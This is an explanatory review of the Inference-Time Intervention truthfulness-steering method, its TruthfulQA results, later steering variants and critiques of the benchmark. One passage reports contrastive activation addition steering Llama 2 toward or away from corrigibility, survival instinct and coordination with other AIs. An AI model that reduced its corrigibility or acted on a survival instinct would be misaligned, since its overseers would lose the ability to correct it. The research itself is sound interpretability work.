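# Inference-Time Intervention: how the 2023 Harvard truthfulness paper was received and what it influenced

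## The ITI paper: its method and reported results

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) is a method for making a language model answer questions more truthfully without retraining it. While the model writes, ITI adds a fixed set of numbers to some of its internal calculations to push the output towards the kind of answer that people have labelled true. Kenneth Li, Oam Patel, Fernanda Viégas, Hanspeter Pfister and Martin Wattenberg, all at Harvard, published the method in June 2023 in *Inference-Time Intervention: Eliciting Truthful Answers from a Language Model*. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper that year as a spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers.

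*Inference-Time Intervention* starts from an apparent gap between what a language model "knows" and what it writes. A model learns by predicting text, much of it from the web, and that text contains misconceptions as well as facts. The model may therefore give a false answer because it is the likelier continuation, even when the model also has the true one. Li's announcement of the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, reported that a simple classifier reading the model's internal state could tell true answers from false ones with about 83% accuracy, while the model's own answers to the same benchmark scored about 30%. If the information is already inside the model, a small adjustment in the right place might bring it out.

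### Activations, attention heads and probes

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. LLaMA-7B, the Meta model at the centre of the ITI experiments, has 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters, or weights, which stay fixed after training. The numbers the model computes while running are its activations, and they change with every text.

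In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each token the "residual stream". It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a change made in a middle layer can still affect the final choice of word.

Part of what each layer adds comes from its attention heads, parallel units that carry information from one position in the text to another. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads per layer, or 1,024 in total. Each head produces a result of 128 numbers, which the layer maps back into the much wider stream. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer operate independently and that their outputs add up, so ITI can alter one head's output without changing those of the other heads in that layer.

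The classifier in Li's comparison is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into the probability that an answer is true. Training the probe does not change the language model. If the probe does well on new examples, then a weighted sum of the activations carries information about whether an answer is true, but this does not show that the model uses that information.

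### TruthfulQA and its scores

Both the training examples and the test questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built to test whether models repeat human misconceptions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on GPT-3, discarded those it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them first. Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers.

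An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would get a perfect truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues therefore also rated whether an answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty the question raised. Their human participant's answers were truthful for 94% of questions, and both truthful and informative for 87%. For the best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, the figures were 58% and 21%.

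The ITI paper's main score, true\*informative, multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. It rightly gives zero to a model that always declines to answer, but it can differ greatly from the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. For GPT-3, 58% of answers were truthful and 63% were informative, including all of the false ones (42% of the total). The product is about 37%, but only 21% of the answers were both truthful and informative. True\*informative is still a reasonable index for comparing a model with and without ITI.

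Human rating is slow, so Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller GPT-3 model to classify answers as true or false. This "GPT-judge" agreed with human ratings 90 to 96% of the time on models outside its training data. Li and colleagues used judges of this type to rate their generated answers, and also reported MC1, a multiple-choice score. In its original form, MC1 gives the model a point for each question where it assigns the single correct reference answer a higher probability than any of the others. TruthfulQA's creators have since recommended a two-choice replacement in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*.

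### Finding the heads

The first half of ITI is a search for places in the model where true and false answers look different.

Li and colleagues took 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, each labeled true or false. They ran each pair through LLaMA-7B and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, when the model has processed the whole question and answer. They then trained one probe per head and tested it on pairs held back from training. Accuracy varied widely across the 1,024 heads, and the best one reached 83.3%. They ranked the heads by this accuracy and selected the top K to alter. The standard setting for LLaMA-7B is K = 48, or about 4.7% of the heads.

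The ranking rests on the assumption that a head whose activations predict truth well is also a good place to change the model's behaviour. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It applied ITI to the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, a newer model, to make it follow simple formatting rules, such as ending every response with a set sentence. On that task, 650 heads had perfect probe accuracy, so the choice of 48 depended on how the program broke ties, and ITI succeeded on 0.0% of the test questions. Truthfulness is harder to classify than the presence of a formatting instruction, and the original ranking had a best score of 83.3%, with no such tie at the top. Still, the result shows that a probe can be perfectly accurate at a head where intervening has no effect.

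### How large is the gap between knowing and telling?

The 83% and 30% figures measure performance on different tasks. The probe assigns one of two labels to a finished answer, so a coin flip would be right half the time. The model has to write its own answer to a question designed to mislead it. Because this is harder, some of the gap would remain even if the model wrote down everything it "knew".

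Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made a fairer comparison. They defined knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which a scoring method ranks the correct one higher. This definition applies both to a probe on the model's activations ("internal" knowledge) and to the probabilities the model assigns to its output ("external" knowledge). Over about 1,700 factual questions and three models, the internal score was higher than every external one, by a relative average of 40%. The gap ranged from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Google's Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

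In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli found that a model's apparent hidden knowledge was mostly visible in its output scores. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, and half did. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%, yet a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). Without a probe, the difference between the model's output scores for YES and NO already ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, but every difference fell on the YES side of the cut-off. Moving that one cut-off raised accuracy to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

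These findings do not quite contradict each other, since Gekhman and colleagues also compared their probe with output probabilities and still found a gap, though on a different kind of question. They suggest that models sometimes encode more information than they express, that the amount varies a lot between models and tasks, and that the contrast in Li's announcement overstates it. Villuri and colleagues add a warning about probes like those in ITI. When models write free-form answers, ten surface features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Some of the 83.3% could therefore reflect how true answers on TruthfulQA tend to be worded.

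### The shift

For each selected head, ITI needs a vector in the head's 128-dimensional activation space that points from "false" towards "true". Li and colleagues tried more than one way to compute this vector and settled on the mean difference, which they call "mass mean shift". This is the average of the head's activations over the true answers minus the average over the false answers. With this method, the probes are used only to choose the heads.

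The second half of the method takes place while the model writes. Equation 2 of the paper gives the altered calculation for one layer, leaving out the parts of the layer that ITI does not touch. In simpler notation, it is

$$x' = x + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_h (a_h + s_h), \qquad s_h = \alpha\, \sigma_h\, \theta_h .$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and $x'$ is the stream after the attention heads have added to it.
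- $H$ is the number of heads in the layer, and $h$ picks out one of them.
- $a_h$ is the head's ordinary output, which brings in information from other tokens.
- $s_h$ is the shift that ITI adds to that output.
- $Q_h$ is the matrix that maps the result from the head's small space back into the stream.
- $\theta_h$ is the truthful direction for that head. For heads outside the top K it is zero, so nothing changes there.
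- $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, a measure of how much they normally vary.
- $\alpha$ is the strength of the intervention, which the user sets.

Without $s_h$, this is the ordinary transformer calculation. The shift moves each selected head's output by α standard deviations in the truthful direction. Suppose that a head's activations have a standard deviation of 0.2 along that direction, and that α is 15, the paper's standard setting. If the direction has length 1, as in Cai and colleagues' restatement of ITI, the shift is 15 × 0.2 = 3.0. The head's activations usually stay within a few tenths of their average along this direction, so a shift of 3.0 takes the output well outside its normal range. Because the shift is scaled by σ, a head whose activations vary twice as much gets a shift twice as long.

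The model then picks its next token as usual, and ITI applies the same shift at every token after that. ITI does not check whether an answer needs correcting, so questions the model would have answered correctly get the same shift.

This indifference to the text is also why the method costs so little to run. None of α, σ, θ and Q depends on what the user asks, so one can work out the total shift for a layer in advance:

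$$b = \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_h s_h$$

The result is one constant vector per layer, which can be stored as a bias term, a constant that a layer adds to its output regardless of input. In LLaMA-7B, this requires 4,096 extra additions per token in a layer that already performs about 200 million multiplications. The altered model is then an ordinary model file that needs no special software. Li released one such file, *honest llama2 chat 7B*, under the account name likenneth. Another, jujipotle's *honest_llama_7B*, stores the shift for the original LLaMA-7B with α = 15 and 48 heads.

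Researchers still use ITI on models newer than those Li and colleagues designed it for. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) uses it as a baseline on Qwen3.5-9B, where only 128 heads are candidates. It keeps α at 15 and selects six heads, to match the original share of 4.7%.

### Results on LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

The paper's main results are for three models that were current in early 2023: LLaMA-7B, Alpaca and Vicuna. Other groups had made Alpaca and Vicuna by training LLaMA further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The scores are true\*informative, in percent.

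| Model | Without ITI | With ITI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 43.5 | 13.0 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 65.1 | 32.6 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 74.0 | 22.5 |

The Alpaca result is the best known because the abstract reports it, as an improvement in "truthfulness" from 32.5% to 65.1%. Those figures are true\*informative scores, not shares of truthful answers. The mislabelling does not make the method look better, since multiplying by informativeness can only lower a score, but it means that 65.1% is not comparable with a plain truthfulness rate from another paper. Alpaca also improved the most of the three models, with its score doubling while those of LLaMA-7B and Vicuna rose by a little over two-fifths.

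On LLaMA-7B, the paper compared ITI with supervised fine-tuning and few-shot prompting, giving each method the same 5% of the data, around 300 question-answer pairs. ITI did better than supervised fine-tuning, which retrains the model's weights on good answers, but worse than few-shot prompting, which puts some example questions with good answers before the new question. Few-shot prompting scored 49.5 and ITI 43.5, though prompting is the easiest of the three to apply and needs no access to the model's internals. Combining ITI with few-shot prompting did better than prompting alone, which suggests that ITI's shift does something the examples don't. Lin and colleagues had meant TruthfulQA for models that had seen none of its questions, and suspected that few-shot scores would overstate truthfulness in real use. Much the same worry applies to ITI, because its directions also come from TruthfulQA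 answers.

Part of ITI's appeal in 2023 was that it needed little data. It could find usable directions with a few hundred labelled examples, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to make a model behave better, needs people to rate large numbers of outputs. The abstract also reports that a stronger intervention makes answers more truthful but less helpful, so the user has to choose its strength, α, with both in mind.

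### What the authors did not claim

Li and colleagues were fairly careful not to overclaim. They presented TruthfulQA as a measure of a model's tendency to avoid common misconceptions, not of truth in every sense. They did not explain mechanistically how the selected heads come to separate true from false, or what later layers do with the shifted values. They stated that ITI alone was far from sufficient to ensure truthful answers, though they hoped it could become part of a broader approach.

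The abstract says only that language models "may have an internal representation of the likelihood of something being true". In the forum announcement, Li made the stronger claim that language models have a good grasp of real-world truth, but called ITI an "initial exploration". One reader commented that the results were useful but worried that people would take them as proof of a clean concept of truth inside the model. The reader acknowledged that the authors had not claimed this, and suggested that ITI may mostly shift the model towards a more careful and hesitant style, which happens to produce fewer false statements on this particular set of questions.

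## How representation engineering, CAA and later variants used the idea

Earlier in 2023, before ITI was published, Alexander Turner and colleagues described activation addition (ActAdd), which also steers a language model by adding a vector to its activations. To make the vector, the user runs the model on a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. The user then adds the difference to the activations for a new text. Li and colleagues cite ActAdd as earlier work on changing a model's style.

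ITI is so similar to activation addition (ActAdd) that a commenter on Li's forum announcement described its shift as apparently an independent development of the same method. The commenter also questioned the name, since "inference-time intervention" could equally mean switching a head off, while "activation addition" describes the operation. Li and colleagues cited ActAdd, so they knew of it by the time they published, but it is unclear whether they had arrived at the idea separately. Adding a vector predated ITI, whose own contributions were to compute the vector from hundreds of labelled answers, use probes to choose the heads, and test which kind of vector steers best.

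### The mean difference and the probe's direction

The result that later researchers repeated most often concerns the choice of vector. A trained probe's weights already supply a direction, fitted to separate true answers from false ones. On LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues compared this direction with the mean difference, a random direction, and one from Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an earlier method for finding a truth direction from unlabeled pairs of answers. They searched for the best strength for each direction separately.

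| Direction | Best α | True\*informative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3 |

Steering along the mean difference raised the score by 11.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the probe's direction. A push of the same nominal strength in a random direction did almost nothing, so the gain depends on the direction. The mean difference also disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more than the probe's direction did. Its advantage may come partly from allowing a stronger push before the model's answers get worse.

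A simple case shows how a good classifier can be a poor steering vector. Suppose that the activations for true and false answers form two bell-shaped clouds with means $\mu_T$ and $\mu_F$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes their spread. The best linear classifier then has weights proportional to

$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_T - \mu_F),$$

whereas the mean difference is just $\mu_T - \mu_F$. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the most weight to coordinates with little noise. Say there are two uncorrelated coordinates, both 1 higher on average for true answers, with a variance of 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The classifier's direction is (1, 100), so a push along it moves almost nothing but the second coordinate. If later layers mainly use the first coordinate, the probe classifies very well and hardly steers at all. The mean difference, (1, 1), moves both. Li and colleagues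 did not establish whether anything like this happens in LLaMA-7B.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern for another concept, utility, which is how good or bad a situation is. They cut off 250 short scenarios midway and had LLaMA-2-Chat-13B continue each one twice, once with a utility direction added and once with it subtracted. A sentiment classifier then checked whether adding the direction produced the more positive continuation. Logistic regression, the type of probe used in ITI, gave the direction that classified scenarios most accurately, but adding or subtracting it changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. The mean difference performed best overall across tests of classification, steering and removal. In *DISCO*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) cited four papers, including ITI's, that had found the mean difference better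 than the alternatives.

### Representation engineering

Zou and colleagues gave the name representation engineering (RepE) to a broad programme of reading and controlling concepts such as honesty, power-seeking and emotion in a model's activations. They cite ITI in only one sentence, for finding directions that have a causal influence on a model's output, and discuss ActAdd at about the same length, so RepE is better seen as a parallel project than as an extension of ITI.

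The simplest control method in representation engineering is the reading vector. To get one for honesty, researchers pair each of a set of ordinary texts with two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. They record the model's activations under both instructions and subtract one from the other. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most, then reduces these differences to a single direction. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough, and none needs a label for whether it is true. To steer the model, researchers add the reading vector to its activations. As in ITI, every input gets the same vector, and Zou and colleagues suspected that this limits how well the method can work.

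Their contrast vector removes that limit. For each new question, the model processes the same text under two prompts, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and the difference between the two sets of activations becomes the steering vector. Changing an early layer alters the activations in later ones, so when several layers are steered, the procedure computes each layer's contrast vector only after changing the layers before it. The whole method takes more than three times the usual computation.

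Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) moves the cost into training. It attaches small trainable matrices, called adapters, to the model's attention weights and trains them to reproduce the effect of the contrast vector. For each layer $l$ that it targets, the training minimises

$$\left\lVert R(M', l, x) - \left( R(M, l, x) + \alpha\, v^{c}_{l} + \beta\, v^{r}_{l} \right) \right\rVert_2 .$$

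$R(M, l, x)$ stands for the original model's activations on text $x$, and $R(M', l, x)$ for those of the model with adapters. The vector $v^{c}_{l}$ is the contrast vector, $v^{r}_{l}$ is an optional reading vector, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their strengths. After training, one can merge the adapters into the model's weights, so the model runs at its normal speed. ITI's stored bias terms don't slow the model either, but they are the same for every input, while the effect of changed weights depends on the text.

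Zou and colleagues tested all three on MC1, the TruthfulQA multiple-choice score, with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat. The unsteered model scored 35.9%. The reading vector raised this to 42.4%, LoRRA to 47.5% and the contrast vector to 54.0%, while a variant of ActAdd reached 38.8%. They did not include ITI, whose directions come from TruthfulQA itself, in the comparison. The reading vector, the closest of the three to ITI, gained 6.5 points, about a third of the contrast vector's 18.1. This is fairly strong evidence that a fixed vector misses much of the possible improvement, though the contrast vector also used extra computation on every question.

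### Contrastive activation addition

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) has a closer link to ITI. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues published the method in December 2023 in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. CAA descends from ActAdd, and Turner co-wrote the paper. It replaces ActAdd's single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs and averages over them to reduce the noise in the vector.

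Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different endings, the letter A and the letter B. One letter stands for the behaviour of interest and the other for its opposite. The steering vector for layer $L$ is

$$v_{MD} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(p,\, c_p,\, c_n) \in \mathcal{D}} \left[ a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n) \right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of questions, $p$ is a question, $c_p$ and $c_n$ are the letters for the behaviour and its opposite, and $a_L$ is the residual stream at the answer letter. Since the two prompts in a pair differ by one token, most of what has nothing to do with the behaviour cancels out.

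The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so this is the same calculation that ITI performs in each head. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that ITI used the same "Mean Difference" extraction, but present two changes as advances on it. CAA adds its vector directly to the residual stream at a single layer, so it needs no search for heads, and they tested it on a wider range of behaviours in models already trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

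Li and colleagues had found that ITI did worse without the search for heads, scoring 35.4% on true\*informative when applied to all heads, against 42.3% with selected heads. That result does not directly apply to CAA, which intervenes at one layer, whereas ITI without selection changes every layer.

The seven behaviours were coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction or changes from humans), hallucination, myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later), survival instinct, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. Without steering, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. Sycophancy was an exception on this test, as its score fell from 0.63 whether the researchers added the vector (0.60) or subtracted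 it (0.56). The other six behaviours moved in the intended direction both ways, which suggests that the mean difference is useful for much more than truthfulness.

### Variants that change one part of ITI

Other researchers kept most of ITI and replaced one component. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) changed when the shift applies and how strong it is. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed how to choose the heads. Torop and colleagues moved the shift to an earlier point inside the head. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) let the direction depend on the input. All four groups compared their method with ITI on TruthfulQA. The scores below are percentages.

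| Variant | Model | Score | Unsteered | ITI | Variant's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | True\*informative | 66.5 | 76.1 | 80.6 |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MC1 | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |
| Torop and colleagues | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Both truthful and informative | 46.1 | 67.1 | 83.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Both truthful and informative | 56.7 | 50.9 | 78.5 |

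Wang and colleagues describe their score as truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, but their numbers fit the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. For the unsteered Llama 2 7B, 93.7% of answers were truthful and 63.0% were informative. The product of those figures is 59.0%, but they report 56.7%.

**When and how strongly to steer.** Where ITI's shift is constant, Cheng and colleagues adjust theirs by keeping the probes running while the model writes. After each token, the probes on 24 selected heads give an average probability $p$ that the answer is going wrong. The strength of the shift is

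$$r = \begin{cases} \alpha\, p & \text{if } p > \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0.4 and 0.5. By the time $p$ passes the threshold, the model may already have written the false part, so the method deletes the last ten tokens and writes them again with the shift in place.

Most of the improvement seems to come from this step back. Without it, true\*informative fell to 62.1%, which is worse than no steering. Replacing the variable strength with a constant one gave 82.1%, slightly better than the full method, although MC1 dropped from 48.7% to 43.0%. Cheng and colleagues use the probe's weights as their steering direction, and their scores for ITI are identical to those for their own method with a fixed strength throughout. Their "ITI" may therefore be the probe-weight version, which Li and colleagues had found to be weaker, so the comparison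 with ITI needs some care.

Zhan and colleagues change how heads are chosen for steering, because a linear probe can miss information that a head encodes nonlinearly. For each head, they train an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from it. Each code is a string of eight symbols from a vocabulary of 32, and training makes the codes of answers with the same label more similar. One small network then learns which codes are typical of true answers, and another learns which are typical of false ones. The head's score is the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones by the ratio of the two networks' probabilities. The method steers the 48 highest-scoring heads with ITI's mean difference, and steers more strongly where the score is higher.

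On five Llama models, this raised MC1 by between 10.5% and 25% relative to ITI. The largest relative gain, 81.5%, was on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but mostly because ITI did so badly there. The improvement over the unsteered model was about 4 points. ITI lowered MC1 on four of the seven models compared. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the likely cause on Qwen and Llama 3.1 is grouped-query attention, a newer design in which several heads share some of their computations. This can't be the whole explanation, because Torop and colleagues got a large gain from ITI on LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has that design. Torop and colleagues tuned the strength and the number of heads for each model. In Zhan and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, ITI's MC1 score varied between 21.9% and 35.2% depending on the strength.

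**Where inside the head.** For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the other token's value the head brings in. ITI adds its vector after this mixing is complete. DISCO, Torop and colleagues' method, computes mean differences for the queries and values and adds them before it. They worked out the effect on the head's output for token $t$:

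$$\tilde{a}_t = \tilde{A}_t V + \alpha_v v, \qquad \frac{\tilde{A}_{ti}}{\tilde{A}_{tj}} = \frac{A_{ti}}{A_{tj}} \exp\!\left( \frac{\alpha_q\, q^{\top}(K_i - K_j)}{\sqrt{d'}} \right).$$

$V$ holds the values, $A_{ti}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to token $i$, $K_i$ is token $i$'s key and $d'$ is the dimension of the head's space. A tilde marks quantities after steering. Shifting the values by $\alpha_v v$ shifts the output by the same amount, because the attention weights add up to 1. The value shift has the same form as ITI but differs in where the vector comes from and how the heads are chosen. Shifting the queries by $\alpha_q q$ redirects the head's attention towards tokens whose keys point along $q$, which ITI cannot do directly.

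The 83.1% in the table comes from steering values alone. Steering queries alone did worse than ITI on written answers (65.8%) but better on two-choice questions (84.4% against 78.6%). Torop and colleagues suggest that redirecting attention helps when the right answer is already in the prompt. A simpler method, shifting the input that all heads in a layer share, reached 82.3% on written answers, so most of DISCO's lead over ITI on that test does not require separate control of queries and values.

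Wang and colleagues argue that true answers don't form a single cluster in activation space, because a confident statement and a careful hedge can both be true but have quite different activations. IDEEA therefore sorts each head's true activations into a few clusters, does the same for the false ones, and pairs each false cluster with a true one so that the resulting directions are as similar as possible. While the model writes, the better of IDEEA's two versions picks the stored direction closest to the line of the current activation, with the aim of disturbing the rest of the activation's content as little as possible. The method resembles RepE's contrast vector but takes less compute, since the model doesn't have to process each question several times.

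Averaged over six models, this version improved on the unsteered score by 34.2%, compared with 16.2% for ITI and 10.8% for CAA. On Llama 2 7B, however, an existing technique called spectral editing of activations did better, scoring 87.3%.

ITI's own results vary too much across the four papers to rank the variants against one another. Cheng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested ITI on the chat version of Llama 2 7B with the same two judge models, but it raised the score by almost 10 points in one paper and lowered it by about 6 in the other. Their prompts, data splits and settings differed. For similar reasons, it is unclear whether intervening on selected heads works better than intervening on a whole layer. CAA beat ITI by 10 points in Torop and colleagues' test of written answers on LLaMA 3.1 8B, but lost to it by 16 in Cheng and colleagues' test.

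### ITI as a baseline and a tool

The variants are good evidence of ITI's influence. Torop and colleagues rank attention heads by how well they separate a concept, and describe this as the standard that Li and colleagues set. Wang and colleagues start from ITI's equation and call the mean difference the dominant choice among steering methods that need no training.

Researchers now apply ITI to behaviors other than truthfulness. Torop and colleagues used it to increase or decrease models' inclination to seek power or wealth. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, ITI raised the share of safe replies to malicious prompts from 74.0% to 79.1%. It also raised the success rate at turning left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones from 12.0% to 36.6%.

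ITI has also become a packaged tool. IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a tutorial for its AISteer360 toolkit, shows how to apply the method in a few lines of code. It recommends the mean difference as the direction and uses the original settings for LLaMA-7B. In the tutorial, ITI raises that model's MC1 score from 27.5% to 34.0%. This shows that the code works more than it measures how well the method works, because IBM scored the model on all 817 TruthfulQA questions after using 797 of them to choose the heads and compute the directions. When Li and colleagues kept the two sets of questions separate, ITI's multiple-choice score on LLaMA-7B was 28.8%.

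## What the TruthfulQA gains measured and what they cost in helpfulness

The evidence for ITI and most of its variants comes from TruthfulQA scores. Critics have questioned the model that grades the answers, the use of TruthfulQA questions to compute the steering directions, and the wording of the benchmark's reference answers.

### Is the automatic judge reliable?

The forum reader who suspected that ITI mostly makes a model more careful also skimmed the answers in the paper's appendix and guessed that GPT-judge had misclassified 10 to 20% of them. That is somewhat higher than the 4 to 10% error rate that Lin and colleagues measured on most models, but not implausible. The judge was 89.5% accurate on their human participant's answers, which were true far more often than the answers in its training data. It may therefore also do a little worse on a model that steering has made more truthful.

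Random errors of this size would make ITI look worse than it is. Suppose that a share $p$ of answers is true and that the judge gets any answer wrong with probability $e$. The measured share is then

$$\hat{p} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p,$$

so a real gain shows up multiplied by $1-2e$. On LLaMA-7B, the share of answers judged truthful rose from 31.6% to 49.1%, or 17.5 points. With an error rate of 15%, the real gain would have been 25 points. To inflate the gain, the judge would need a bias towards the kind of answer ITI produces, for example by mistaking a cautious tone for truth.

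Li and colleagues tested for such a bias by rating LLaMA-7B's answers by hand, without knowing which ones came from the steered model. They found that GPT-judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and slightly underestimated informativeness, but did not favour either version. They attributed this lack of favouritism to ITI not drastically changing the text's style, whereas the forum reader thought that much of the gain came from style. They checked only one model and did the rating themselves, but the result is decent evidence that the gain did not come from a bias in the judge.

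Nobody can rerun the original judge, because by February 2024 OpenAI had withdrawn Curie, the GPT-3 model it was built on. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, trained two replacements from Llama 2 7B, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness, and warns that they may fail on questions outside TruthfulQA. Wang and colleagues used this pair for IDEEA. Other researchers ask a general-purpose model to grade the answers. Zhan and colleagues used gpt-5-mini, and *WAQS* (2026), which steers with a quadratic probe instead of a linear one, prompts its judge for a "Yes" or "No".

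*Truth Knows No Language* (2025) compared several of the newer judges with human raters in English, Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The best judge of truthfulness, a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, agreed closely with the raters in all five languages. A judge of informativeness reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

But scores from different judges are hard to compare. *WAQS* reports a best true\*informative score of 20.4% for Llama 2 7B with steering, while Wang and colleagues report 56.7% for Llama 2 7B without steering. Prompts and other settings may explain part of this difference, but it is much larger than most gains that steering papers report.

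Judge models now also label the answers used to build some steering vectors. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns steering vectors into edits of a model's components. Using labels from QwQ-32B, it raised the TruthfulQA accuracy of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct from 40.3% to 53.1%. With labels from Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy reached 50.6%, so most of the gain did not depend on the choice of labeller.

### Training on the test

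A forum user asked why the representation engineering paper had not compared its methods with ITI, and another user relayed an answer from Andy Zou, the paper's first author. Zou said their method was unsupervised, whereas ITI used TruthfulQA questions for training and validation and so violated the "true zero-shot nature of the task". Zou added that they had tried the LLaMA-2 version of ITI that Li had released, but it still did worse than their methods.

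Lin and colleagues define a zero-shot test as one in which the model's weights aren't updated by gradient descent and the prompt contains no TruthfulQA examples. ITI arguably meets this definition, since it trains only its probes and doesn't change the prompt. But Lin and colleagues held their own baselines to a stricter standard, "true zero-shot", which also forbids tuning prompts or settings on TruthfulQA examples in any way. ITI clearly fails this standard, because Li and colleagues computed the directions from TruthfulQA answers and used 81 of its questions to set the number of heads at 48 and α at 15.

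Inference-Time Intervention used two-fold cross-validation for most of its results. It split the questions in half, computed the directions from one half, tested the model on the other, and then swapped the halves. No question helped compute the direction used to test it, which is a good answer to the worry about leakage, where the method would simply have stored the test answers.

Testing on a held-out half of TruthfulQA does not answer Zou's complaint. The same three people wrote both halves, with the same aim of catching models that repeat misconceptions. If the right response to many of the questions is to deny what the question assumes, a direction found on one half can reflect that pattern and raise scores on the other. Li and colleagues found that truthfulness levelled off early as they added training questions, and that as few as 40 samples were enough to find usable heads and directions.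 They took this to mean that the truthful direction is easy to find, but the same would be true of a habit of answering trick questions warily.

Fine-tuning and few-shot prompting used the same 5% of TruthfulQA questions as ITI, so the ranking of those three methods is fair. But ITI's 65.1% on Alpaca doesn't show that the steered model is more truthful than a model that scores lower without having seen any TruthfulQA questions.

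### Answers that give themselves away

Alexander Turner and Mark Kurzeja, then working on a Google DeepMind project, found that one can do well on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without reading the questions. Turner went through 256 questions and identified two tricks for doing this.

One trick is to rule out any option that implies another, since only one can be correct. For example, "Jesus turned water into wine" implies "water can be turned into wine", so the first can be ruled out. The other trick is to choose the odd one out. For a question about staring at your reflection in a lake, most of the options have you falling in, drowning or falling in love with yourself, and the correct one is that nothing happens. Random guessing would score 22.4%. Combining the tricks gives 79.6% in theory, though Turner later noted that this is probably a slight overestimate. A simple program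 that used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the tricks without access to the questions got about two-thirds right, compared with about 60% for GPT-4 at its release.

TruthfulQA's creators replied that the tricks only work if the model sees all the options together, which had become common practice. They released a binary version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question, matched in format and length where possible. Models scored similarly on the two versions, and nearly all did better on the binary one. They concluded that models had not been exploiting the extra options much. The higher binary scores are weak evidence for this, because guessing alone scores 50% on that version.

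The binary version also has shortcuts. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, September 2026) described each of the version's 1,580 answers by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its number of words, their average length, and how varied they are. A logistic regression on these features, with no access to the question, distinguished correct from incorrect answers 68.9% of the time. Negations provided most of the signal, and removing only the negation count reduced accuracy to 62.5%. In an earlier test, which the paper cites, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on the answer options alone, and it reached 83%.

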